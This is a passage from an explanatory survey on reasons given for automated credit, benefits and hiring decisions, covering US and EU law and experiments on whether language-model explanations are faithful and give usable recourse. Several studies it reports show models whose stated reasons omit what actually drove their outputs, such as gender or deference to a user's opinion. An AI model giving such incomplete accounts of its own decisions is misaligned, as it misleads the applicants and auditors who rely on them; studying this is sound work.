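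Sometimes no stated reason would help an applicant get approved. Cheon and colleagues construct a small example with two features, whether a person is 60 or over and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. In the invented data, 30 of the 40 younger people with savings repaid their loans, while no other group repaid more than a third of the time. The most accurate model therefore approves younger savers and refuses everyone else. An older applicant who read "savings" on a notice could save for years and still be refused, although 20 of the 70 older people in the data did repay. A lender that computed responsiveness scores for this applicant would find that every feature scored zero, and could at least avoid sending bad advice.

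The score averages over random changes, so a feature can score low even though an applicant who knows exactly what to aim for might succeed by changing it. The score also covers one feature at a time, so it misses cases where two modest changes would work together. The researchers tested changes by running models and did not follow any borrowers. The failure rates from their credit test give the share of notices for which acting on a single item would fail, but how many people act on a notice at all is unknown.

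### Reasons that help only a challenge

Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file and, as Regulation B requires, lists the bankruptcy as its reason. One applicant did go bankrupt and can only wait, while another was refused because a stranger's bankruptcy was entered under her similar name. The reason gives neither applicant useful advice, but the second can use it to get the decision reopened by showing that the bankruptcy isn't hers. Her next step depends partly on where the lender got the entry. If it came from a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes, so she knows whose records to dispute.

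A true reason can also reveal something unlawful. The person in the givemecredit case could not change their age or number of dependents, but a lawyer would want to know that both ranked among the top four. These rankings would give the lawyer something to ask about, although neither would prove discrimination by itself and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to consider age in certain scoring systems. The list based on responsiveness gives advice on income and credit lines, so it would not raise those questions. If a lender sent only that list, this person would have a better chance at the next loan but would lose their best evidence about the earlier decision. Regulation B already forbids this where age was a principal reason, since the lender must disclose every principal reason. It makes sense to send both lists and label them clearly.

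How useful a stated reason is in a dispute also depends on the law at the time. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. For example, a lender that penalises gaps in employment may refuse more women without recording anyone's sex. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", which allowed challenges to a practice that fell more heavily on one group, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026 and declared that the Act does not recognise such claims. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

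*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged the bureau's changes in federal court in October. If the changes stand, "length of employment" will be as accurate a reason as before, but a woman who was denied a loan over a career break will be less able to use it to contest the decision under this Act.

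Colorado will require more than a list of reasons. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them and provide a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover those two activities. For someone with a false entry on file, access to the data may be more useful than a list of reasons, because a notice that gives four reasons would not reveal an error that affected the fifth-ranked factor.

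### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

EU law connects explanations with contesting more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

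SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the leading case on how companies must explain automated decisions under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and an Austrian court found that its answer had not met the GDPR's standard. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every computational step is not enough.

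The Court tied this right to the right to contest. It also suggested that a company might satisfy it by telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. This is a surprising way to help people contest decisions, because Freiesleben and colleagues, as described earlier, doubt that a counterfactual can show that someone's own case was decided wrongly. It could still reveal that the company had used a wrong date or a stranger's debt, which would be enough to start a dispute. The Court also held that a company that objects to disclosure on trade secret grounds must give the contested information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

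Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the machine didn't decide alone, so it would also cover the hospital if a manager glanced at the model's output before rejecting the applicant. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 depends on the same category, so a person refused credit or a job in late 2026 probably can't rely on it yet and will have to use the GDPR.

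### Understanding before recourse

If a list of reasons can't serve every purpose equally well, someone has to decide which purpose comes first. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that explanations should aim at understanding, and that giving people explanations aimed at recourse is ethically worse.

They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age weighed most in the decision. Telling the applicant about debt and income gives them something to do, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien had already argued in 2022 that such statements are recommendations and should not count as explanations.

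Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main objection is that advice moves responsibility onto the person who receives it. They describe a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next home, but it would be absurd as an explanation, since the fault lay with the building, and a tenant who believed it might never make a claim. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think recourse explanations similarly assume that the system behind the decision is fair and reliable, which they consider the wrong assumption for AI systems with a record of bias. Even a fair model may call for an explanation at another level, for example when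 its output reflects how police have treated a neighborhood.

Defenders of recourse reply that it helps people plan their lives. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) value recourse because it lets a person reverse harmful decisions across a range of situations, including ones that have not yet arisen. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh set out this defence before rejecting it. Someone who knows which steps lead to a loan can plan the next few years around them. People could also tell a program which steps they are willing to take and get advice that fits. A 65-year-old who needs the money gains little from learning that they are too old, unless they have the time and means to complain.

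The fire example is persuasive largely because the landlord broke the law. Many refusals are different, because heavy debts do make a loan riskier, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes belongs with the applicant. In the loan case, the bank could also disclose both counterfactuals, which would remove most of the conflict. If it will disclose only one, their argument seems right, because a bank has little motive to hide advice about debt and may have a strong one to hide that age decided the case. The argument supports a duty to disclose the main reason first, which is roughly what Regulation B already requires, but it doesn't support withholding the advice.

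### When the lender uses a language model

A scorecard has a fixed list of factors, and the lender can look up how many points each one earned. Suppose a lender gives a language model the whole application, including a letter about why the applicant left their last job, and asks it whether to lend. Regulation B would still require reasons that accurately describe the factors considered, but the lender would have no list of factors to consult, because every word of the letter went into the model. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, or change parts of the letter and see what happens. If the model wrote "unstable employment", the phrase would look like a reason code, but it would not be calculated from the points that decided the case, as a scorecard's reason code is. Experiments on language models are needed to test whether such phrases match what drove the decision, because the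 rules on notices and the tests on credit data can't settle it.

The responsiveness score doesn't carry over directly to letters either. Cheon and colleagues limit it to models whose inputs are meaningful facts about a person, each with known bounds, and a letter has no such bounds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit, so the applicant whom the hospital rejected could not use it to demand reasons.

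A lender can avoid part of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as income and time in the current job, and leaving the decision to a scorecard. The reasons would then describe the scoring accurately, but they could still be based on a misread document. If the model recorded a two-year posting abroad as two years out of work, the notice would give "length of employment" as the reason, and the applicant would need to see the extracted facts to find the error.

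## Experiments on the reasons language models write

An organisation can decide by fixed rules and have a language model write the explanation, instead of having the model read documents for a scorecard. This arrangement is easy to test, because anyone who has the rules can work out exactly which changes would have reversed a decision. Arunkumar tested it on rules for public benefits and for access to computer systems, and found that models often give a true reason, but that a person could act on it and still get the same result.

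### A true reason and a second denial

In the United States, a family with net assets above $100,000 can't get public housing. A separate rule excludes a family that owns a home suitable for it to live in. Arunkumar gave both rules to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, along with an invented application from a family that breaks both. The model explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would deny it again because of the home.

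Like the earlier explanation that cited only software experience, this one is true but lacks recourse validity. To state that property exactly, let *x* be the facts of an application and *D* the decision rule. Let *Δ* be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define what the person is asking for. (A student refused one kind of grant doesn't have recourse just because they could apply for another kind.) The explanation is recourse-valid if

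*D*(*y*) = allow for some *y* that differs from *x* only in *Δ*

Arunkumar then shows how to predict from the rules alone when an explanation will fail. Call a set of facts a reason if it forces a denial whatever the other facts are, and if no smaller part of it would. As long as the request itself doesn't force the denial, an explanation is recourse-valid if and only if

*Δ* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*

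The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason, so that the cited facts form what mathematicians call a hitting set. If it cites no fact from a reason, every fact in that reason stays the same, and those facts are enough to force another denial. If it cites a fact from every reason, the facts that stay the same don't contain a complete reason, so they can't force a denial, and some change to the cited facts must bring approval. This result was already known in formal work on explanation, and Arunkumar adds only the condition that the request stays fixed.

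The housing family has two reasons against it, its assets and its home. They share no facts, so an explanation must cite both. Reasons can also overlap. Suppose the hospital rejects anyone with no certificate and less than three years in post, and also anyone with no certificate and a gap in employment. An applicant who falls under both rules can escape both by getting the certificate, so an explanation that gives only one rule in full will still be recourse-valid.

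This definition is easy to satisfy. An explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't say which change, and one that cites every changeable fact always passes. The definition also treats facts as independent, but changing one can change another. For example, if the housing family sold its home, the proceeds could push its assets back over the limit.

### How often models meet this standard

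Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as small programs. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid), and four cover access to computer systems. In six sets, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that was enough to give recourse. In the seventh, the reasons always shared a fact, so any one of them was enough.

Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained up to 420 denials each. In the standard version, a model received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 141,750 explanations, including those for variants of the prompt. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Hand-made labels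 for 200 explanations led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

Arunkumar used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well an explanation's correctness predicts whether it gives recourse. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores higher on correctness than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a denial had only one reason, citing a true reason predicted recourse well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the small open models. When a denial had several reasons, the AUROC across all 20 models was 0.49. Gemma-3-12B cited a true reason in 88% of its explanations of such denials but gave recourse in only 23%, the lowest share of any model. The highest share was 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

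More capable models generally did better, and so did models that reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning on, or up in one case, raised four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Four open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
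| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The last row comes from only 34 denials, in which the applicant would have to change 4.5 facts on average to succeed. In these tests, the frontier models used low reasoning effort or, in one case, the default setting. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%. A refusal notice that lists the usual maximum of four reason codes could fail in the same way if a fifth rule also applied.

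Organisations often use one language model to grade another's output, and in Arunkumar's experiment the accuracy of the grades depended heavily on the question asked. Three models were given the rules, the case and an explanation. When asked whether the reasons were true, they approved 84% to 89% of explanations, and their ratings predicted recourse only slightly better than chance. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 when asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. Another judge reached only 0.67 on the same question, so an auditor would need to test a judge on some cases with exactly computed answers before relying on it.

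### Remedies, and whether the advice works as written

The simplest remedy was to add one sentence asking the model for every rule that caused the denial. This raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 23% to 84% and helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Adding reasoning as well brought the two models tested to 97% or 98%. The explanations became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. In access control, a full list may also help an attacker learn the rules. Arunkumar considers this risk less important for benefits, where an applicant who is told only one of three reasons may lose months.

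In the three small models tested, asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. An organisation that owns the decision rule can instead compute the reasons and put them in the prompt. When given every reason, the same three models averaged 95%.

Arunkumar also tested the advice as written, by extracting the changes that each explanation proposed and applying the rules to the changed application. When the prompt asked what the person should change, more than 80% of the three models' explanations proposed something usable, but only 17% to 21% of explanations led to approval. In another test, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote to the applicant at whatever length they needed. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the changes were extracted,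 so these figures are less certain than those for recourse validity.

The rules are also simplified, and the version for food assistance covers only one-person households. Arunkumar counted every combination of facts equally, so the results don't show how often real applicants face several reasons. In the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons were cases where the person could not qualify by changing anything within their power. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' responses included this information, although it would be the most useful thing for these people to learn.

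### When the model explains its own decision

In Arunkumar's experiment, rules made every decision and the models only described the decisions. The hospital's model makes the decision itself, and nobody can look up its rule. To give the applicant useful advice, the model would have to predict its own response to a CV it hasn't seen. Researchers test whether models can do this by asking a model for a counterfactual about its own output and then running it on the altered input.

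Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. In one task, a model judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran each of seven models on all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer. They then asked the model to change the house's features so that the model would have answered differently.

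They measured the size of a change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. The overshoot is how much larger the proposed change was than the smallest one that would have worked, so an overshoot of 100% would span the whole dataset. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave these results:

| Task | Valid when asked for any change | Overshoot | Valid when asked for the smallest change | Overshoot of the valid ones |
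|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| House prices | 100% | 42% | 40% | 1% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

When o3 was free to make any change, it didn't have to find the borderline. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. The equivalent advice to the payroll applicant would be to come back with a doctorate and thirty years' experience, which would probably work but which she couldn't do. When asked for the smallest change, o3 usually proposed one that was too small to alter its answer, and an applicant who followed such advice would be rejected again. The other six models showed the same trade-off.

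Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for these failures. They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so a decision boundary that shifts with the wording was not the main cause. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four houses correctly every time in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 examples of another model's written reasoning and found that it compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer. It wrote as if some other model would make the judgement. Telling it to predict its own answer raised the validity of its counterfactuals on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training gives models no incentive to learn how they would behave in a separate conversation.

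Free text produces more varied results. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six kinds of text. In one example, a model correctly answered 16 to a word problem about a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it wrote one whose correct answer was 22, and then answered 26 when it solved the new problem. On such mathematics problems, between 0% and 13% of the models' counterfactuals produced the intended answer. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, five of the seven models reached 84% or more. Two of those five, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, had similar success rates of 84% and 90%, but Mistral changed about 14% of the text on average and Llama about 30%.

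Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that counterfactuals must be tested in a new conversation. On the mathematics problems, none of Mistral Small's counterfactuals worked in a new conversation, but 86% appeared to work when the earlier exchange was still in the model's context. An applicant who asks a chatbot what to change in her CV, makes the change and asks in the same chat whether the CV is now good enough may get a similarly unreliable yes.

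### Where larger models do better

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified movie reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. It then tried to edit the text so that its own answer would reverse. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

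This doesn't necessarily contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, because the two studies cover different ranges and measure different things. The smallest model in Mayne's study had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gain that Kalyvas and colleagues found came below that size. With the standard prompt, Qwen's success rate on reviews rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion, but only to 94% at 72 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not find the smallest edit that would have worked. They could measure how much of the original text an edit preserved, but this was only weakly related to model size. Larger models are therefore better at writing a text that reverses their own answer, but these results don't show that they can identify the smallest edit that would do so.

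Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their results are mixed. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six kinds of text, while the larger Gemma model did much worse than the smaller Gemma model on one of them, a test of how two sentences relate. All three studies used models released by mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about whether current frontier models have the same difficulty.

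Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important. But they didn't reliably reverse more answers, and for one Qwen model the success rate on reviews fell from 92% to 82%. Readers who judge these explanations by how sensible they look may therefore prefer less effective ones.

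### Whether the stated concepts mattered

Even an explanation that offers no advice is a claim about what influenced the output. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Walk the Talk?* by changing one concept in a question at a time. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

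To turn this into a score, they calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's effect on the answers:

effect(*C*) = average over alternative values *c′* of *D*ₖₗ( *P*(answer | *C* changed to *c′*) ‖ *P*(answer | original) )

Here *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if changing the concept leaves them unchanged. The second number is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question. A model scores close to 1 if its explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

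| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions for each task, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the models is unreliable. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

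Some explanations left out a concept that had made the models more cautious. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models gave ambiguous facts as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, so the mention of wealth had evidently contributed to their refusals, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 had the best overall score on these questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so an auditor would learn more from a list of the omitted concepts than from the score.

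These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning. In one task, the model matched an invented client to one of 13 financial advisors and listed the three of 18 facts about the client that had influenced it most. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was and listed the three most important risks in it. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, ran the model three times and calculated the share of runs in which the output changed, which they call the factor's necessity.

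The stated reasons were informative but incomplete. Changing the factor that a model listed first led to a different advisor 73% of the time on average, compared with 48% for the factor it listed third. But in 57.6% of the advisor cases, at least one unlisted factor scored higher than the weakest listed one. The figure was lower for risk ratings, at 25.8%, partly because each prompt contained only three or four risks. The advisor figure probably overstates the problem, because it compares the best of 15 unlisted factors with the worst of three listed ones, and with only three runs, chance could have affected the scores. On average, the three listed factors had slightly higher necessity than the three strongest unlisted ones (0.584 against 0.561), but the gap should have been much larger if the models could identify their main influences.

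A factor's necessity doesn't show whether it offers recourse. To test a factor such as income, Pawar and colleagues moved it to the opposite end of its scale, which a real client usually can't do, and they counted any change of advisor, even if it wasn't an improvement. A factor can also matter even if its necessity is low. In the public-housing case, the assets and the home were each enough to cause the denial, so changing only one of them leaves the denial in place, and both would have a necessity of zero. Pawar and colleagues therefore also measured sufficiency, which is how often the output stays the same when one factor is kept and the other changeable ones are removed. By this measure, more reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to list, and the share of advisor cases in which it left out a stronger factor fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting.

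Training may also reduce omissions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict their answers to altered questions. In one of the paper's examples, the model followed a user's opinion without mentioning it before training. After training, it first reasoned towards its own answer and then stated that it was deferring to the user. A reader could then tell that the answer would change if the user's opinion were removed.

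### What a reader can infer from a fluent, true reason

Suppose the hospital's applicant reads that the model rejected her because of a two-year gap in employment. If the gap is real, she can reasonably treat it as a likely influence, especially if it comes first in a list of reasons. But she can't conclude that it was the main influence or the only obstacle, and she can't rule out gender just because the explanation doesn't mention it. If she has no such gap, she has grounds to ask for a review.

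Readers given one reason for a decision may easily assume it is the only one. Arunkumar had six language models act as applicants who had been denied for several reasons, showed them explanations of the denials, and asked which facts they would change. When the explanation gave one correct reason, 73% of their answers changed only the facts in that reason, and at most 4% of any model's answers covered every reason. When the explanation gave all the reasons, between 11% and 96% of each model's answers covered every reason. The result doesn't show how people would behave, but a person given one reason would have no more grounds than the models had to suspect another.

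The applicant would learn more by asking whether a certificate would get her an interview if nothing else in her CV changed. The model's answer would be weak evidence, for the reasons above. The hospital could get a better answer by adding the certificate to her CV and running the model on it several times, each in a new conversation. It could also run the model on versions of her CV with different changes to look for one that would get her an interview, without relying on the model's account of itself.

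## Experiments that edit concepts in the prompt

Someone using a chatbot can reword a prompt and see whether the answer changes, even though they can't retrain the model or change its internal activity. The hospital's recruiter can do the same with the screening prompt and the CVs in it. There are too many possible edits to try by hand, so researchers have written programs that look for the words that affect the answer and change them. These programs run the model on the altered prompts, so their results don't depend on counterfactuals that the model writes about itself.

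### How ConceptX scores a word

ConceptX, the method from Amara and colleagues described earlier, runs a model on versions of a prompt with some content words deleted or replaced. To select the content words, it ignores words such as "the" and "is", looks up the rest in ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts, and ranks them by how many links they have to other concepts. In practice, it usually keeps all the ranked words.

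When ConceptX uses neutral replacements, another language model supplies them. In one example, "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team" becomes "Mention the ideal aspects of an individual in a group". Neutral words keep the sentence grammatical, so a change in the response is less likely to come from broken grammar.

The model answers every variant, and ConceptX gives each variant a value:

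*v*(*S*) = cos( Emb(*f*(*S*)), Emb(*t*) )

Here *S* is the set of concepts left in place, *f*(*S*) is the model's response, and *t* is the target text. Emb turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how closely two such lists align. The score of concept *i* is

*φᵢ* = (mean *v* of variants that keep *i*) − (mean *v* of variants that change *i*)

Suppose the prompt is "Describe an ideal CEO. You are a woman." and the target is a stereotyped answer about women. If we count only "woman" and "CEO" as concepts, there are four variants, which might give these values:

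| | "CEO" stays | "CEO" changes |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" stays | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "woman" changes | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The score for "woman" is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 − (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25, and the score for "CEO" is (0.80 + 0.50)/2 − (0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 0.15. The word "woman" therefore moves the response towards the stereotype more than "CEO" does.

This average is a simplified form of the Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures how adjectives in a prompt affect a model's accuracy, uses the standard formula:

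*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out concept *i*, and *M* is the number of concepts. With two concepts, the formula gives the same 0.25 and 0.15. With three or more, the results can differ, because the Shapley formula weights each set according to its size while ConceptX weights all variants equally.

A prompt with ten concepts has 1,024 variants, and one with twenty has more than a million. ConceptX therefore runs the variants that change exactly one concept, plus a random sample of the others. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares other shortcuts with the full calculation. Even with sampling, Amara and colleagues used prompts of fewer than 60 tokens (words or parts of words) in their main tests, whereas a CV has several hundred.

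### What happened when researchers edited the top word

Amara and colleagues tested whether the scores were useful for changing text. They had models classify movie reviews as positive or negative, used each method to pick the word most responsible for the sentiment, and deleted that word. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of the original sentiment.

| Method of picking the word | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
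|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| ConceptX, deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| TokenSHAP, which scores every token | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini to name the word | 0.417 | 0.417 |

ConceptX did almost twice as well as random choice, but asking GPT-4o mini worked much better. TokenSHAP also beat ConceptX on Gemma. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma relies more on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX ignores. Ignoring these words would be a serious problem with a CV that says "no gaps in employment".

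The test is also limited as evidence about recourse because a separate classifier scored the edited reviews. The results show how much sentiment a word carried, but not whether Gemma or Mistral would have changed its own answer. The use of a separate classifier may be why GPT-4o mini has the same figure in both columns.

In a separate safety test, deleting the word that ConceptX scored highest cut the rate of harmful responses by almost half. Deleting a word chosen by GPT-4o mini, or adding a reminder to respond responsibly, worked slightly better. Amara and colleagues argue that ConceptX is still more transparent and reproducible than asking a model to choose the word. Those qualities matter to an auditor, who has to show how they reached a finding, but a user who only wants a better answer has little reason to prefer ConceptX. All the models in these tests were small, and GPT-4o mini dates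 from 2024, so the results might differ with current models.

### When the influential concept is gender

ConceptX did better at finding a known source of bias. Amara and colleagues wrote 240 prompts that combined a neutral request, such as one for career advice, with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases on all three models they tested, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the word "woman" or "man" as when it was the model's original response. An auditor who already suspects gender bias can therefore look for it by using one of those words as the target.

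Such a finding could support a complaint, but it isn't acceptable as advice. A chatbot user might get a less stereotyped answer if she deleted the sentence about her gender, but she would have to hide a fact about herself to be treated fairly, and she might want advice that takes that fact into account. The payroll applicant could try to remove every sign of her gender from her CV, including her first name and the women's football team she coaches. This might work, but the hospital should be the one to change.

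The score would not be enough to win her complaint either. A response can be close in meaning to "woman" just because it mentions women, without treating them any worse. Stronger evidence would come from running the model many times on two CVs that differ only in gender and comparing how often it invites each applicant.

### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

A high score shows which word matters but doesn't tell the user what to write instead. An earlier method, from Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, returns a complete edited prompt. It looks for the prompt *x* that solves

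minimise *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, LLM(*x*₀), LLM(*x*)) ≥ *δ*

where *x*₀ is the original prompt, *f* counts the edits, *g* scores how the new response differs from the old one, and *δ* is the difference the user wants. The score might measure, for example, how likely the new response is to contradict the old one. The program hides one to three consecutive words, has a small language model fill the blank, and runs the main model on the result. It then continues from the most promising versions. In one example, a chatbot gave an informative answer about its job once "worst part" became "most important part".

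On 500 prompts, Luss and colleagues found an edit that led to a contradictory response in 58% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and on how many words the program hid at a time. The edits changed the equivalent of 19% to 32% of the words. In another comparison, the program's edits produced contradictions at least 75% of the time, while edits written by Llama 3.1 8B did so at most 15% of the time. Llama was a weak baseline because it is a small model and had one attempt at each prompt, while the program could try many edits. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are much better at this kind of edit.

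A simple version of the search tries every remaining piece of the prompt in each round, so a prompt with 20 pieces could take 210 runs. The main version stops at a budget that the user sets, which makes it practical for long documents, but it may miss an edit that would have worked. Any edit it returns has passed the threshold once, but a smaller edit may exist, and the original prompt might sometimes produce the new response by chance.

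Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, account for random variation in a model's output by running each version of a prompt at least ten times. They define an explanation as a set of words that moves the average result across a threshold when hidden, if no smaller part of the set would do the same. In one test, two small models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged the stories' political leaning. One headline, about a candidate who challenged Trump to a debate, led OLMo, one of the models, to write right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to zero, but hiding "to" reduced it to one. An explanation can therefore meet the definition and still make little sense to a reader, and with only ten runs per word, some words will meet it by chance.

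Goethals and colleagues also tested whether their explanations could guide edits to new prompts. They took 100 new headlines containing many of the words that had most often tilted stories to the right, and replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit". The share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. They did not compare this with replacing other words, which might also have lowered the share. In a similar test on sentiment, paraphrasing the sentences their method had identified reduced the average negative sentiment of the resulting stories from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement apparently came from the paraphrasing itself rather than the choice of sentences.

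Sometimes the search finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this can be informative, because the cause may be in the model and not in the prompt, in which case rewording won't help. But a failed search is weak evidence of this, because the program has a time limit and may have run out of time. At ten runs per version, testing each word of a 400-word CV once would take 4,000 runs, before the program tried any pairs of words.

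### Rewording a CV and changing the facts in it

Replacing "lawsuit" with "legal case" leaves a headline true. Some edits to a CV also keep it true, while others are honest only if the applicant's circumstances change first. An experiment can separate these two kinds of edit by holding either the facts or the wording fixed.

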